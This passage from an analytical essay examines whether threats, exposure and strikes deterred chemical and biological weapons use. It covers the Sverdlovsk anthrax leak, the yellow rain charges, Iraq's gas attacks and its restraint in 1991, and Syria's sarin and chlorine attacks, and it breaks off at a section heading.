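Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he privately told President George H. W. Bush that the Americans had been right. He went public on 27 May, telling a Russian newspaper that the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause," the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992). Yeltsin said he had complained to the KGB chief, Yuri Andropov, who asked the defense minister to close the laboratories. Yeltsin later learned that the military had moved them to another region and continued the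 work.

US intelligence analysts took Yeltsin's statement as final proof that they had been right. But Yeltsin was repeating what the KGB had told him, and he released no documents. The general he had put in charge of chemical and biological disarmament soon said publicly that he doubted the military facility was the source. People who distrusted Yeltsin could therefore still believe the Soviet explanation that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

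### How the 1994 study found the source

Meselson's team arrived in the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The medical records were gone, so the researchers first had to find out who had fallen ill. Their best source was a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist married to Meselson, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their families. The team checked the names against gravestones, hospital lists and notes from 42 autopsies. It removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. The team also documented 11 survivors.

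Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept autopsy tissue from 42 of the dead through the years of secrecy. They later re-examined it with two colleagues, and Meselson (1993) summarized their findings in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*. All 42 victims had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, but only nine had it in those of the gut, a pattern that points strongly to inhaled spores. Most also had intestinal damage, because the infection had spread to the intestines through the blood. The photographs of this damage that the Soviet physicians showed American audiences in 1988 were therefore probably genuine, even though the physicians' explanation was false.

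Next the team worked out where people had been when they breathed in the spores. It had home and work addresses for 66 of the 77 patients (by coincidence the same number as the deaths). Most lived and worked in the south of the city, but nine neither lived nor worked there. Five of those nine were military reservists who had attended daytime classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, as one man's diary confirmed, and the reservists went home every evening. If they caught anthrax at the base, it was in the daytime and no earlier than that Monday.

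The researchers then marked each patient's likely daytime position that week on a map. They placed most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on vacation at home. Fifty-seven of the 66 were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that might have taken them through it, such as driving a truck.

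Sheep and cattle died of anthrax that April in six villages, all along the continuation of the same strip. The farthest, Abramovo, was about 50 km from Compound 19, and a veterinary report recorded the first two sheep deaths from anthrax there on 5 April.

Finally, the team compared the line with wind records from the city's airport. Between the reservists' first class and the first human case, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. It blew that way in fewer than 2 percent of the remaining reports for April. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April.

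Contaminated meat is an unlikely explanation for the pattern of cases. It could explain a cluster at one factory, but it would take a coincidence for it to also sicken reservists who were in the area only during the day and to cause cases up to 50 km into the countryside along the path of a single Monday's wind.

### What the study left open

Some of the evidence is unexplained or incomplete. Two documents mention livestock losses before 5 April, one of them on 28 March, which would support the bone-meal story, but the team found no record of an anthrax diagnosis for either. Nobody under 24 appears among the inhalation cases, and the researchers could not say why. They did not interview anyone in Compound 19, so they knew less about the people closest to the source. Their count of survivors is probably incomplete, because the hospital lists named many more patients than the team could confirm.

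Russian officials have exploited such gaps. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the defense ministry's biological weapons directorate, claimed that nobody on the base had fallen ill and that foreign experts had found four different strains, too many for one accident. The first claim is wrong, because the government's own list of the dead includes five residents of Compound 19. The second is harder to dismiss, because an earlier genetic study had reported signs of mixed strains in some victims.

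In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) recovered the bacterium's genetic sequence from the preserved tissue of two victims and compared it with 193 other strains. They found no mixture of strains in these two samples, though they could not rule one out in other victims. They also found no sign that anyone had genetically engineered the strain or selected it to resist drugs. It closely resembled strains from natural outbreaks.

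The Soviet stockpiles held only unmodified strains, so a natural strain does not show that the work was innocent. The 1994 study did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the BWC, because the treaty allows defensive research and the Russian military said it had been developing a vaccine. Meselson and colleagues estimated a much smaller release than American analysts did, which left a defensive explanation possible. In *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, a US official told The Moscow Times that the question of a formal violation was still open. The evidence that Compound 19 made weapons comes mainly from defectors such as Kenneth Alibek, who said it produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Given what is now known about the rest of the program, they are probably right.

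### Yellow rain

While scientists were arguing about Sverdlovsk, the United States made a second accusation, which held up much less well. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig charged that the Soviet Union was supplying fungal toxins to its allies in Laos and Cambodia. The alleged toll in Laos alone was at least 6,500 deaths by the end of that year (Tucker 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*). The main witnesses were refugees from the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight the Laotian communists. Most described a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and some handed over leaves and bark with yellow spots.

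*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson 2008) reports that in January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defense laboratory, examined a sample of yellow rain under a microscope and saw mostly pollen. Laboratories in several other countries found the same in every one of at least 100 samples. US officials answered that the pollen was a deliberate ingredient, and one called the result a "very clever, clever mixture." But the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots contained the same blend, which made a Soviet factory an unlikely source.

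Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who studied wild honeybees, recognized the spots from a description as bee droppings. In March 1984, he, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched a swarm in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of these spots over about an acre while flying almost too high to see. Refugees who said they had survived attacks identified honeybee droppings as the poison.

A few laboratories had reported fungal toxins in samples, but more careful tests did not confirm the charge. In 1984 Meselson pointed out that nobody had found a single munition containing toxins in seven years of reports, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*. He was hardly neutral by then, but government laboratories made most of the pollen findings. A minority of refugees described smoke or powder of other colors, and some of them may have been describing tear gas or ordinary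 munitions, which Laotian and Vietnamese forces did use against the Hmong. Washington was still repeating the toxin charge in 1987, as Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) noted in *Yellow Rain*, and had not withdrawn it by 2001, when Tucker still treated the matter as unresolved.

The false accusation about yellow rain made the accurate accusation about Sverdlovsk less credible. The journal that published Meselson's 1988 article introduced it with an editorial calling the evidence for both accusations "largely discredited." Readers who knew that US intelligence had mistaken bee droppings for a weapon had some reason to distrust what it said about anthrax. Wrong accusations can also weaken deterrence directly, because a government that expects blame whether or not it cheats gains less by complying.

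### Fifteen years to a proof

The yellow rain charge began to lose credibility within months because half a dozen governments had samples that anyone with a microscope could check, whereas the evidence at Sverdlovsk was in a city that Moscow controlled. American intelligence was roughly right about what had happened there by 1980, but it kept most of its evidence classified, and some allies and independent experts thought the public evidence was weak. A government usually has to persuade others that a violation happened before it can punish it, and Washington could not persuade them for most of the 1980s.

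Meselson and colleagues published their map in November 1994, almost three years after the Soviet Union dissolved and too late for any penalty to deter the government responsible. Soviet officials had responded to the accident by moving anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan.

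## Why did Iraq use chemical weapons in the 1980s but not against the coalition in 1991?

Unlike the Soviet Union, which built a biological arsenal but never fought the war it had planned for, Iraq had usable chemical weapons and fought several enemies between 1983 and 1991. It gassed Iranian soldiers and Iraqi Kurds until 1988. In early 1991 it lost a war to a coalition led by the United States and apparently kept its chemical weapons in storage. About a week after that war ended, it dropped sarin on Iraqi rebels. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq throughout, so a change of leader can't explain why it gassed some enemies and not others.

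### Gas against Iran

Saddam invaded Iran in September 1980, expecting a quick victory, but by mid-1982 his army was on the defensive against massed infantry attacks. The main account of his response is the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* (2004), better known as the Duelfer report after Charles Duelfer, who led the work. The group, an American-led team, searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, interviewed Iraqi scientists and officials, and read captured documents.

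Iraq's defense ministry launched a large-scale chemical weapons program in June 1981. West German companies supervised the construction of the main plant, using pesticide production as a cover story. Iraq later declared that it had used almost 19,500 chemical bombs, more than 54,000 artillery shells and 27,000 rockets between 1983 and 1988. In 1984 it became the first country to use a nerve agent in battle. The Iraq Survey Group gives casualty estimates for 14 attacks during the war, which it describes as a selection:

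| Year | Attacks listed | Estimated casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 2 | About 3,000 |
| 1984 | 2 | About 2,600 |
| 1985 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 1986 | 2 | 8,000–10,000 at al-Faw; thousands at Um ar-Rasas |
| 1987 | 2 | 8,000 |
| 1988 | 5 | Thousands at Halabja and thousands at al-Faw; hundreds or thousands in each of three other attacks |

Numerical estimates for eight of the attacks total roughly 25,000 dead and wounded, and the other six attacks add at least several thousand. Iraq mostly used mustard, a blister agent, so most of these people probably survived. For most of the battlefield attacks, the estimates don't show whether hundreds of people died.

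Iraq used almost two-thirds of these weapons in the last 18 months of the war. It first used gas to stop Iranian offensives, but by the spring of 1988 it was also using gas in its own offensives. Saddam and his subordinates came to believe that chemical weapons had saved the country.

Iran had complained of gas attacks for some time before outsiders confirmed them. On 7 March 1984, the International Committee of the Red Cross announced that 160 wounded men in Tehran hospitals showed signs of exposure to banned substances. The first UN specialist mission investigated that month and confirmed that gas had been used, but did not say who had used it. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Chemical Warfare In The Iran-Iraq War 1980-1988*, the mission's evidence substantially supported Iranian allegations of at least six other attacks in three weeks. By 1986 the specialists were naming Iraqi forces,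 and by the end of the war seven UN missions had documented repeated use.

Iran tried to stop Iraq from making chemical weapons. Its jets attacked the main plant in the summer of 1985, and it fired a Scud missile at the site in October 1986. Iraq moved air defenses there and kept producing the weapons. Iran could threaten little else, because it was already using most of its resources to try to overthrow Saddam.

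### Halabja and the Anfal campaign

On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in northern Iraq that Iranian troops and Kurdish guerrillas had just captured. It was the deadliest chemical attack on civilians in the Iran-Iraq War. About 5,000 people died and another 10,000 were left blind, maimed or disfigured, according to the Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iraq Used Sarin in 1991*. The Iraq Survey Group says only that there were thousands of casualties.

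Some people have blamed Iran for the attack, citing signs that cyanide killed some of the victims. Iraqi officials told UN inspectors in 1991 that they had never produced cyanide for use as a weapon, but Iraq was a suspect, so their denial is weak evidence. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* notes that Iraq had the necessary materials, though nobody can clearly show that it made such a weapon. Iraq had also been gassing people for years. An Iraqi court later convicted Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam's cousin, over the attack, and Iraq executed him in 2010.

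Al-Majid also ran the Anfal, a campaign against the rural Kurds of northern Iraq that lasted from February to September 1988. The army destroyed villages in areas where guerrillas operated. It used gas to kill villagers and drive others from their homes, and soldiers then rounded up the survivors. Estimates of the dead usually range from 50,000 to 100,000, though Kurdish officials have given figures as high as 182,000. Most of the victims died from gunfire rather than gas. The villagers had no air force or missiles to retaliate with, and no ally was willing to retaliate for them.

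### Why nobody punished Iraq

Identifying the attacker was much easier here than at Sverdlovsk, because Iran had thousands of living victims whom foreign doctors could examine. By late 1983 American intelligence was describing "almost daily" Iraqi use of chemical weapons. *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (Battle, 2003) contains the declassified documents that show how Washington responded. According to one State Department account, the United States did little beyond watching the Iraqi program because it was neutral in the war, needed to protect intelligence sources, and saw little chance of success.

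That neutrality was largely nominal. The Reagan administration had decided that an Iranian victory would harm American interests, and from 1982 it helped Iraq with loans, intelligence and diplomatic support. A presidential directive on the war, signed in November 1983, dealt with protecting oil supplies and did not mention chemical weapons. The next month Donald Rumsfeld, then a presidential envoy, met Saddam in Baghdad and did not raise the subject, but he told the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that chemical weapons were one of the things making it hard for Washington to help.

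On 5 March 1984 the United States publicly condemned Iraq's use of gas, and in the same statement criticized Iran for trying to eliminate the Iraqi government. It also stopped an American company from shipping Iraq ten tons of a chemical that could be used to make weapons. When a reporter asked whether the finding that Iraq had used gas would affect plans for closer relations with the country, the State Department's spokesperson said no. Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior official there, privately assured an Iraqi envoy that American efforts to prevent an Iranian victory "remain undiminished," according to The Nation's *US to Hussein*.

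Iran asked the UN to condemn Iraq by name. Washington told its delegate to lobby for a motion of "no decision" on Iran's draft resolution, and to abstain if that failed. On 29 March an Iraqi diplomat, Nizar Hamdoon, told the State Department that his government preferred a statement by the Security Council's president to a resolution. It wanted the text to mention earlier resolutions and progress toward ending the war, without naming any country as having used chemical weapons. The next day the council issued a presidential statement that condemned chemical weapons but didn't name Iraq. As Battle shows, an American official noted that the text had "all three elements Hamdoon wanted."

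The council became a little firmer in March 1986, when it said in a presidential statement that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons. But in Resolution 612, passed in May 1988, two months after Halabja, it condemned their use in the war and said it expected "both sides" to refrain. The council never imposed sanctions on Iraq for using gas.

Other powers also wanted Iraq to survive. Moscow stopped selling Iraq arms when the war began but resumed in 1982. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the American, British, French and Russian governments all backed Saddam for similar reasons: they opposed Iran's revolutionary government, wanted arms sales and Iraqi oil, and thought he would be strong and easy to manage.

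More pressure might have worked. According to a State Department paper from November 1984, Iraq stopped using gas after an American protest in November 1983 and resumed in February 1984. But Iraq was expecting a major Iranian offensive that February, and its army publicly warned the invaders that it had an "insecticide" for every harmful insect. Iraq may have paused over the winter simply because its commanders had less need of gas.

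In 1988, satellite images showed that Iranian troops were about to exploit a gap in Iraq's defenses, and American intelligence officials told Iraq where those troops were, according to *America helped Saddam Hussein as he gassed Iran, CIA files show* (2013), a Foreign Policy investigation reprinted by The Gazette. The officials knew that Iraq had used chemical weapons and would probably do so again. Iraq then used mustard and sarin before four major offensives that relied on American imagery and maps, according to GBH's *New Details on How U.S. Helped Saddam as He Gassed Iran* (2013), which covers the same investigation. The evidence comes from CIA reports declassified since 2007 and interviews with former officers, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The U.S. Knew Iraq Was Using Chemical Weapons, Helped Out Anyway*.

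Warren Nelson, in *Foreign Policy magazine says US 'helped Saddam as he gassed Iran'*, objected that the documents show only that Washington helped Iraq's defenses while Iraq was using gas, not that it helped with the gassing. This distinction affects how much blame American officials deserve, but it matters much less for deterrence, because in either case Saddam could see that Washington kept helping him despite his use of gas.

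### Iraq's chemical weapons in the Gulf War

In April 1990 Saddam threatened to burn half of Israel with chemical weapons. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) reports that he feared a surprise Israeli attack like the 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. So he was threatening to retaliate, not to strike first. A month before invading Kuwait in August 1990, he told his advisers that if the fighting went badly, the Americans, the British or the Israelis would use atomic weapons on him. He said he would then have to use his chemical and biological weapons because "I have no alternative," according to a recording quoted in The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*.

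By that August, Iraq had deployed 1,000 chemical bombs and 50 chemical warheads for missiles that could reach Israel. During the war it fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities, all with conventional warheads, according to Golov's *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (2013).

Iraqi restraint at the front is less certain. *Iraq's Use of CW in Gulf War* (1997) cites wartime press reports that Saddam had authorized front-line commanders to use chemical weapons once the ground offensive began. A British signals officer said he had heard the order on an Iraqi command network. If these reports are right, either the commanders themselves partly decided to hold back, or something prevented them from carrying out the order. But the reports depend on unnamed intelligence sources and one man's account of an intercept. No investigation has established that Iraq made a significant chemical attack on coalition troops.

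### Did American threats deter Saddam?

On 9 January 1991, a week before the bombing began, Secretary of State James Baker met Aziz in Geneva and gave him a letter for Saddam from President George H. W. Bush. Bush wrote that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons and that "you and your country will pay a terrible price" for such acts. Baker went further, warning Aziz that if Iraq used these weapons, Americans would demand vengeance and the aim of the war would become "the elimination of the current Iraqi regime." Many people later took these warnings as a nuclear threat.

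Aziz read a photocopy of the letter with trembling hands, according to Time's *Last Gasps on the Negotiation Trail*, but left the sealed original on the table. Buch and Sagan (2013) point out in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* that Saddam may never have read it. He told interrogators after his capture that he hadn't known Baker's threats concerned chemical weapons. Aziz's refusal to take the letter may not have mattered much, because the White House published the full text on 12 January (Fitzwater 1991, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter*). But the letter did not include Baker's more explicit threat to remove Saddam.

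A better reason to doubt the warning worked is that the letter also forbade Iraq to destroy Kuwait's oil fields, and Saddam had them burned anyway. The threat of regime change was also weak, because Baker had already threatened it if Saddam refused to leave Kuwait. David Palkki, then deputy director of an American archive of captured Iraqi records, added that Saddam had believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to overthrow him. A threat deters only if the punishment depends on what the other side does, and Saddam may have thought the Americans would try to overthrow him whatever he did.

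Palkki makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), a summary of a panel discussion. Saddam thought the United States might use them in the conflict over Kuwait even if he held back, and his government had rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad. This weakens the case that nuclear deterrence explains Iraq's restraint but does not refute it, since someone who thinks a nuclear strike is possible still has reason not to make it more likely.

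Fear of retaliation helps explain why Iraq fired only conventional warheads at Israel. Saddam wanted to draw Israel into the war to split the coalition, and a chemical attack would have been the surest way to do it. The Federation of American Scientists attributes his restraint to the threat of retaliation. In July 1990 an Israeli minister, Yuval Neeman, had said that Israel would answer a chemical attack in kind. Golov, who studied the captured records, disagrees. He concludes that Saddam believed he could hit Israel with chemical weapons and planned to do so under certain conditions, which never arose, and that American and Israeli threats had only a minor effect.

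### Could Iraq have used them?

Another explanation is that Iraq could not have used its chemical weapons effectively. Coalition aircraft controlled the sky, and bombing had damaged supply lines and communications. Iraqi nerve agents were also impure and did not keep well.

Palkki rejects this as a complete explanation. In January 1991 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programs, told Saddam that the chemical and biological weapons were ready for use, and Iraq's conventional missiles were reaching Israel and Saudi Arabia. Kamel's assurance is not very reliable, because Saddam's subordinates often told him what he wanted to hear. Saddam also falsely claimed that his chemical arsenal was 200 times more powerful than during the war with Iran. Still, he evidently believed he had the option. The obstacles are a better explanation for what commanders at the front did,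 or failed to do, than for Saddam's decisions about missiles.

### Weapons held in reserve

Buch and Sagan argue that Saddam was saving his chemical weapons as a last resort, to deter a nuclear, chemical or biological attack and to keep the coalition out of Baghdad. Their best evidence is a recording from mid-January 1991. In it, Saddam asks for chemical and biological warheads and bombs to be made available, and names Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities" as targets. He says his forces will use them only if "there is a great necessity." He also plans for someone else to give the order if he no longer can. After his capture, he told interrogators that Iraq had not used the weapons because the war had not threatened its sovereignty, and that people would have called him stupid if he had used them without such a threat.

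The recordings and the interrogations have different weaknesses. Saddam did not make the recordings for outsiders, so they are good evidence of what he told his advisers, but he may have been performing for those advisers. Golov warns that the archive is incomplete because Saddam ordered his staff not to document secret projects and appointed a committee to erase records of his weapons. In the interrogations, Saddam was a defeated prisoner explaining his own conduct, and he had good reason to present himself as a prudent statesman who had not given in to American threats. Researchers have published some of the other records, including 26 translated documents on how Iraq responded to American warnings, which the Wilson Center announced in *New NPIHP Documents Show Iraqi Responses to US Deterrence Signaling*.

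Despite these weaknesses, this explanation is the most convincing, because the recording and the later testimony agree that Saddam meant the weapons for an emergency. But it is closer to the deterrence explanation than its supporters suggest. Saddam did not use his arsenal even though he thought it was enormously powerful and he was losing the war. The most likely reason is that an early chemical attack could have brought the Americans to Baghdad, the outcome he most wanted to avoid. The coalition's ability to destroy his government probably influenced his decision, even if Baker's particular words made little difference.

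Saddam concluded afterward that his threats had kept the Americans out of Baghdad. But Bush had gone to war to free Kuwait, and may never have intended to go further.

### Sarin against the Shia uprising

In March 1991 much of Iraq rose against Saddam, and the rebels took the Shia city of Karbala. Kamel ordered his chemical weapons staff to prepare an attack. According to the Arms Control Association, which drew on the Duelfer report, he first asked for VX, but there was none. His staff rejected mustard because it was too easy to detect and chose sarin. On 7 March technicians loaded sarin bombs onto helicopters, which dropped between 10 and 32 of them on rebels near Karbala.

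The sarin bombs probably did not work properly, and Kamel's office called to complain. Nobody knows how many people the sarin killed. Over the next two weeks, helicopters dropped about 200 large tear gas bombs on rebels around Karbala and Najaf. In one passage the Iraq Survey Group credits chemical weapons with helping to crush the revolt, but this seems inconsistent with its own evidence that the first attacks failed.

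The finding depends on interviews with several members of the Iraqi program, who disagreed about the number of bombs. It also doesn't match what other witnesses described. The Department of Defense's *Possible Post War Use of Chemical War Agents Against Civilians by Iraq* (2000) found that refugees and American veterans had mostly reported blister injuries, which sarin does not cause. White phosphorus or napalm may have burned some of the injured, and those burns can be hard to tell from blister-agent injuries. But the men who described the sarin attack were admitting to their own part in a crime, which makes their account more believable.

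UN inspectors never discovered the attack. Outsiders did not confirm it until 2004, although American troops had been in southern Iraq when it happened.

### Who could hit back

Saddam used gas on Iranians, Kurds and Shia rebels, who could do little more to him than they were already doing, but not on the United States or Israel, which could have done much more. We would expect this if he feared retaliation and felt no taboo against using gas. Iraq had also promised in the Geneva Protocol not to use gas first, but it used gas on its weaker enemies anyway.

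Saddam may instead have used gas whenever he thought his rule was in danger, which would fit most of the same facts. The Iranian offensives and the uprising both threatened his rule, while the coalition stopped before reaching Baghdad. The two explanations differ most over 1988. By that spring Iraq was winning the war, yet it used gas heavily in its offensives and against Kurdish villagers who could not have overthrown him. Impunity explains those attacks better than danger to the regime does. Danger may still help explain why Saddam risked using gas in March 1991, with coalition troops so close.

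The decision not to use mustard is the most direct evidence that Iraq feared retaliation. Kamel's staff were willing to poison Iraqis with a nerve agent but decided against mustard because they worried that the coalition would find traces of it. They were concerned about getting caught and showed no sign of thinking that gas was wrong.

The taboo may still have influenced them through other governments. The coalition let Iraq fly helicopters under the ceasefire and did not intervene when Saddam's forces killed rebels with conventional weapons, but Kamel's staff evidently expected it to react differently to gas. Hamdoon's lobbying in 1984 also suggests Iraq cared about being named as a user of chemical weapons, though not enough to stop using them. So a norm Saddam did not share could still restrain him when a powerful country was prepared to enforce it.

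Saddam was eventually punished severely, but for invading Kuwait. The UN imposed sweeping sanctions in August 1990, and in April 1991 it made disarmament a condition for lifting them. Saddam hid much of his arsenal at first. After an unusually intrusive nuclear inspection that June, he ordered his officials to destroy the hidden chemical and biological weapons in secret. The Iraq Survey Group found no credible sign that Iraq made chemical munitions again, and attributed this to Saddam's wish to end the sanctions or his fear of attack. But his officials kept no proper record of the destruction, so the inspectors could not confirm that the weapons were gone, and the sanctions continued.

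## Did threats, strikes and inspections stop Syria's chemical attacks?

Iraq gassed its weaker enemies for years before any great power threatened to punish it, but in Syria, President Barack Obama made such a threat to Bashar al-Assad's government in August 2012, four months before the first recorded gas attack of the civil war. Over the next six years, foreign governments also tried disarmament, inspections and two rounds of missile strikes. Assad's forces kept using gas through almost all of that period, but they mostly switched from sarin to chlorine, which killed far fewer people.

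### The red line and Ghouta

On 20 August 2012, Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line" for the United States. The first recorded attack followed on 23 December, in Homs. *Nowhere to Hide*, a 2019 study by Schneider and Lütkefend for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks and accepted 336. It attributes about 98 percent of those to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group. The study lists 33 government attacks before the Ghouta attack of August 2013, at least eight of them with sarin. None of the 33 drew a military response, so Assad had eight months of evidence that the threat might be empty.

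In the early hours of 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Eastern Ghouta and Moadamiya, rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. A UN team had arrived in the capital three days earlier to investigate previous attacks.

Estimates of the Ghouta death toll vary widely. The US government announced 1,429 deaths within days, while French intelligence could confirm at least 281 from videos. Schneider and Lütkefend (2020), in *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare*, put the toll at more than 1,000. Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics, refers only to hundreds of deaths. A Reuters report quoted by Al-Bab (2026) gives more than 1,300 for Ghouta and a 2017 attack on the town of Latamenah combined. A government siege of the area made a full count very difficult. But even the lowest figure makes Ghouta a mass-casualty attack, and no other gas attack of the war killed nearly as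 many people.

### The disarmament deal

Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress to approve them. On 9 September he postponed the strikes, and five days later the United States and Russia, Assad's main ally, agreed on a plan to remove and destroy Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day, after staying out for the sixteen years the treaty had been in force. The UN Security Council unanimously backed the plan on 27 September in Resolution 2118.

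Syria declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab. In 2014, ships took the declared chemicals, about 1,300 metric tons, abroad to be destroyed. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all of them are gone and that inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Missile strikes could hardly have destroyed as much, and hitting full storage tanks might have poisoned people nearby.

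The threat of force probably explains why Assad agreed. He gave up his declared weapons in the middle of a war, within a year of joining a treaty his government had always avoided. But the deal also removed the threat. Schneider and Lütkefend argue that Obama had singled out chemical weapons to limit American involvement in the war. Once Obama called off the strikes, Assad could see the red line as "an exit rather than an entry ramp" for the United States.

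### Chlorine

The deal left Assad with chlorine, which remained legal for civilian use. In April 2014, before the declared stockpile had been completely destroyed, Syrian helicopters began dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns along a highway in northern Hama province. They carried out at least 43 attacks in three months. At least 17 hit the small town of Kafr Zita and its surroundings, usually at night. Residents told investigators they had lost track of the dates because there had been so many attacks.

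Schneider and Lütkefend estimate that chlorine accounts for more than 90 percent of the government's chemical attacks over the whole war. Medical workers and rescuers in rebel-held areas counted 188 deaths from chlorine and treated more than 5,000 people injured by it. The low death toll was part of chlorine's appeal to the government, because attacks that killed few people were less likely to make headlines abroad.

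Gas was a small part of a campaign of bombing and siege. In the spring of 2015, rebels drove the army out of most of Idlib province, and the government responded with 58 chlorine attacks. Only three hit places the two sides were fighting over. The others mostly hit rebel-held towns, some far behind the front. Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that the government wanted to make life there so unbearable that civilians would flee or stop supporting the rebels. It was already dropping explosives on residential areas for the same purpose, so it probably saw little moral difference in adding gas.

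### The missile strikes of 2017 and 2018

The government's sarin attacks resumed in December 2016. On 4 April 2017, a Syrian aircraft dropped a sarin bomb on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. Three days later, the United States fired missiles at a government airbase.

On the night of 7 April 2018, two chlorine cylinders hit apartment buildings in Douma, the last rebel-held town near Damascus. The gas sank into a basement where families were sheltering from the shelling, and at least 43 people died. Rescuers had counted more than 23,000 projectiles and only 19 chlorine attacks during the government's campaign to retake the area. Yet almost all survivors remembered being afraid of gas, because many had lived through the sarin attack of 2013.

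Douma surrendered the day after the attack. A member of the town's negotiating committee told Schneider and Lütkefend that he had felt renewed pressure to give in because people feared another attack and saw no "international deterrent." The United States, Britain and France struck government sites on 14 April. By then the attack had helped Assad take the town, and the strikes were too limited to reverse that.

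### Did any of this change the attacks?

Sorting the government's attacks by the dates in Schneider and Lütkefend's 2019 list gives these totals:

| Period | Foreign response | Attacks | Attacks per month | Identified as sarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Dec 2012 – 28 Aug 2013 | Obama's warning | 37 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 29 Aug – 22 Dec 2013 | Threat of air strikes, then the disarmament deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
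| 23 Dec 2013 – 6 Apr 2017 | Removal of the declared stockpile | 250 | 6.3 | 7 |
| 7 Apr 2017 – 7 Apr 2018 | US missile strike | 41 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 8 Apr 2018 – Jan 2019 | US, British and French strikes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacks paused in late August 2013, when American air strikes looked imminent. The pause lasted almost four months, well after the United States postponed the strikes, perhaps because, while inspectors were in the country, Assad did not want to endanger the deal that had spared him.

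After the pause, the attacks became more frequent but much less deadly. Six of the seven sarin attacks in the third period took place between December 2016 and April 2017, and the evidence for the other is relatively weak. So for more than three years after Ghouta, the government apparently used little or no sarin. This was probably due in large part to the deal, which removed the declared ingredients, though Assad may also have feared the response to another sarin attack. Since chlorine killed fewer people in several years than sarin killed in one night at Ghouta, the switch to chlorine may have saved many lives.

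The American strike of April 2017 doesn't seem to have made chemical attacks rarer in general. Government forces carried out fewer in the year after it (39) than in the year before (62), not counting two on the day of the strike. But 33 of the 62 were in Aleppo province, where a long battle for the provincial capital had ended in December 2016. In the rest of the country, the number rose from 29 to 39. The strike may have ended the use of sarin, which does not appear on the list after Khan Shaykhun.

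The case that the 2018 strikes worked is stronger. Schneider and Lütkefend argue that both rounds of strikes restored deterrence, and their 2019 list contains no attack after Douma. But their 2020 update added a May 2019 attack in which government forces fired chlorine rockets at rebels near Kbanah, a village in the northwest.

Attacks declined partly because the government had won around Damascus, where 33 of the previous year's 39 attacks had taken place. But the war continued in the northwest, where the government had used chlorine heavily in 2014 and 2015, so victory near the capital can't explain the whole change. The 2017 strike had punished a sarin attack, and Assad may have concluded that he could still use chlorine without being struck. After Douma he had less reason to think so, because the United States, Britain and France had said publicly that any use of chemical weapons, including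 chlorine, would bring an immediate military response. The aftermath of the Kbanah attack is harder to explain this way, because the 2020 update lists no later attack even though Washington took four months to confirm Kbanah and did not respond with force.

Before-and-after comparisons like these can't prove what caused a change. They cover only one disarmament deal and two rounds of strikes, and the war was changing at the same time. The number of gas attacks rose and fell with the government's offensives, so a quiet month may mean only that the army had just won a battle.

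The data has weaknesses too. Lütkefend and Schneider (2020), in *Methodology*, explain that Syrian doctors and rescuers became better at recognizing and documenting gas attacks after Ghouta, when foreign donors invested more in their training. Some of the apparent increase after 2013 may therefore come from better reporting. Lütkefend and Schneider suspect that they missed many attacks in areas held by the Islamic State. They also can't rule out some false reports, because other things besides chlorine cause breathing difficulties. Where no reliable source had named the attacker, they identified one from the type of munition and other features that matched a few well-investigated cases. Nobody identified the agent in 24 of the 37 attacks before the deal, so the government may have used sarin more often than the table suggests.

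These problems make the smaller differences in the table unreliable, but they are much too small to cast doubt on the main finding that the government carried out many chemical attacks after promising to give up chemical weapons.

### Naming the attacker

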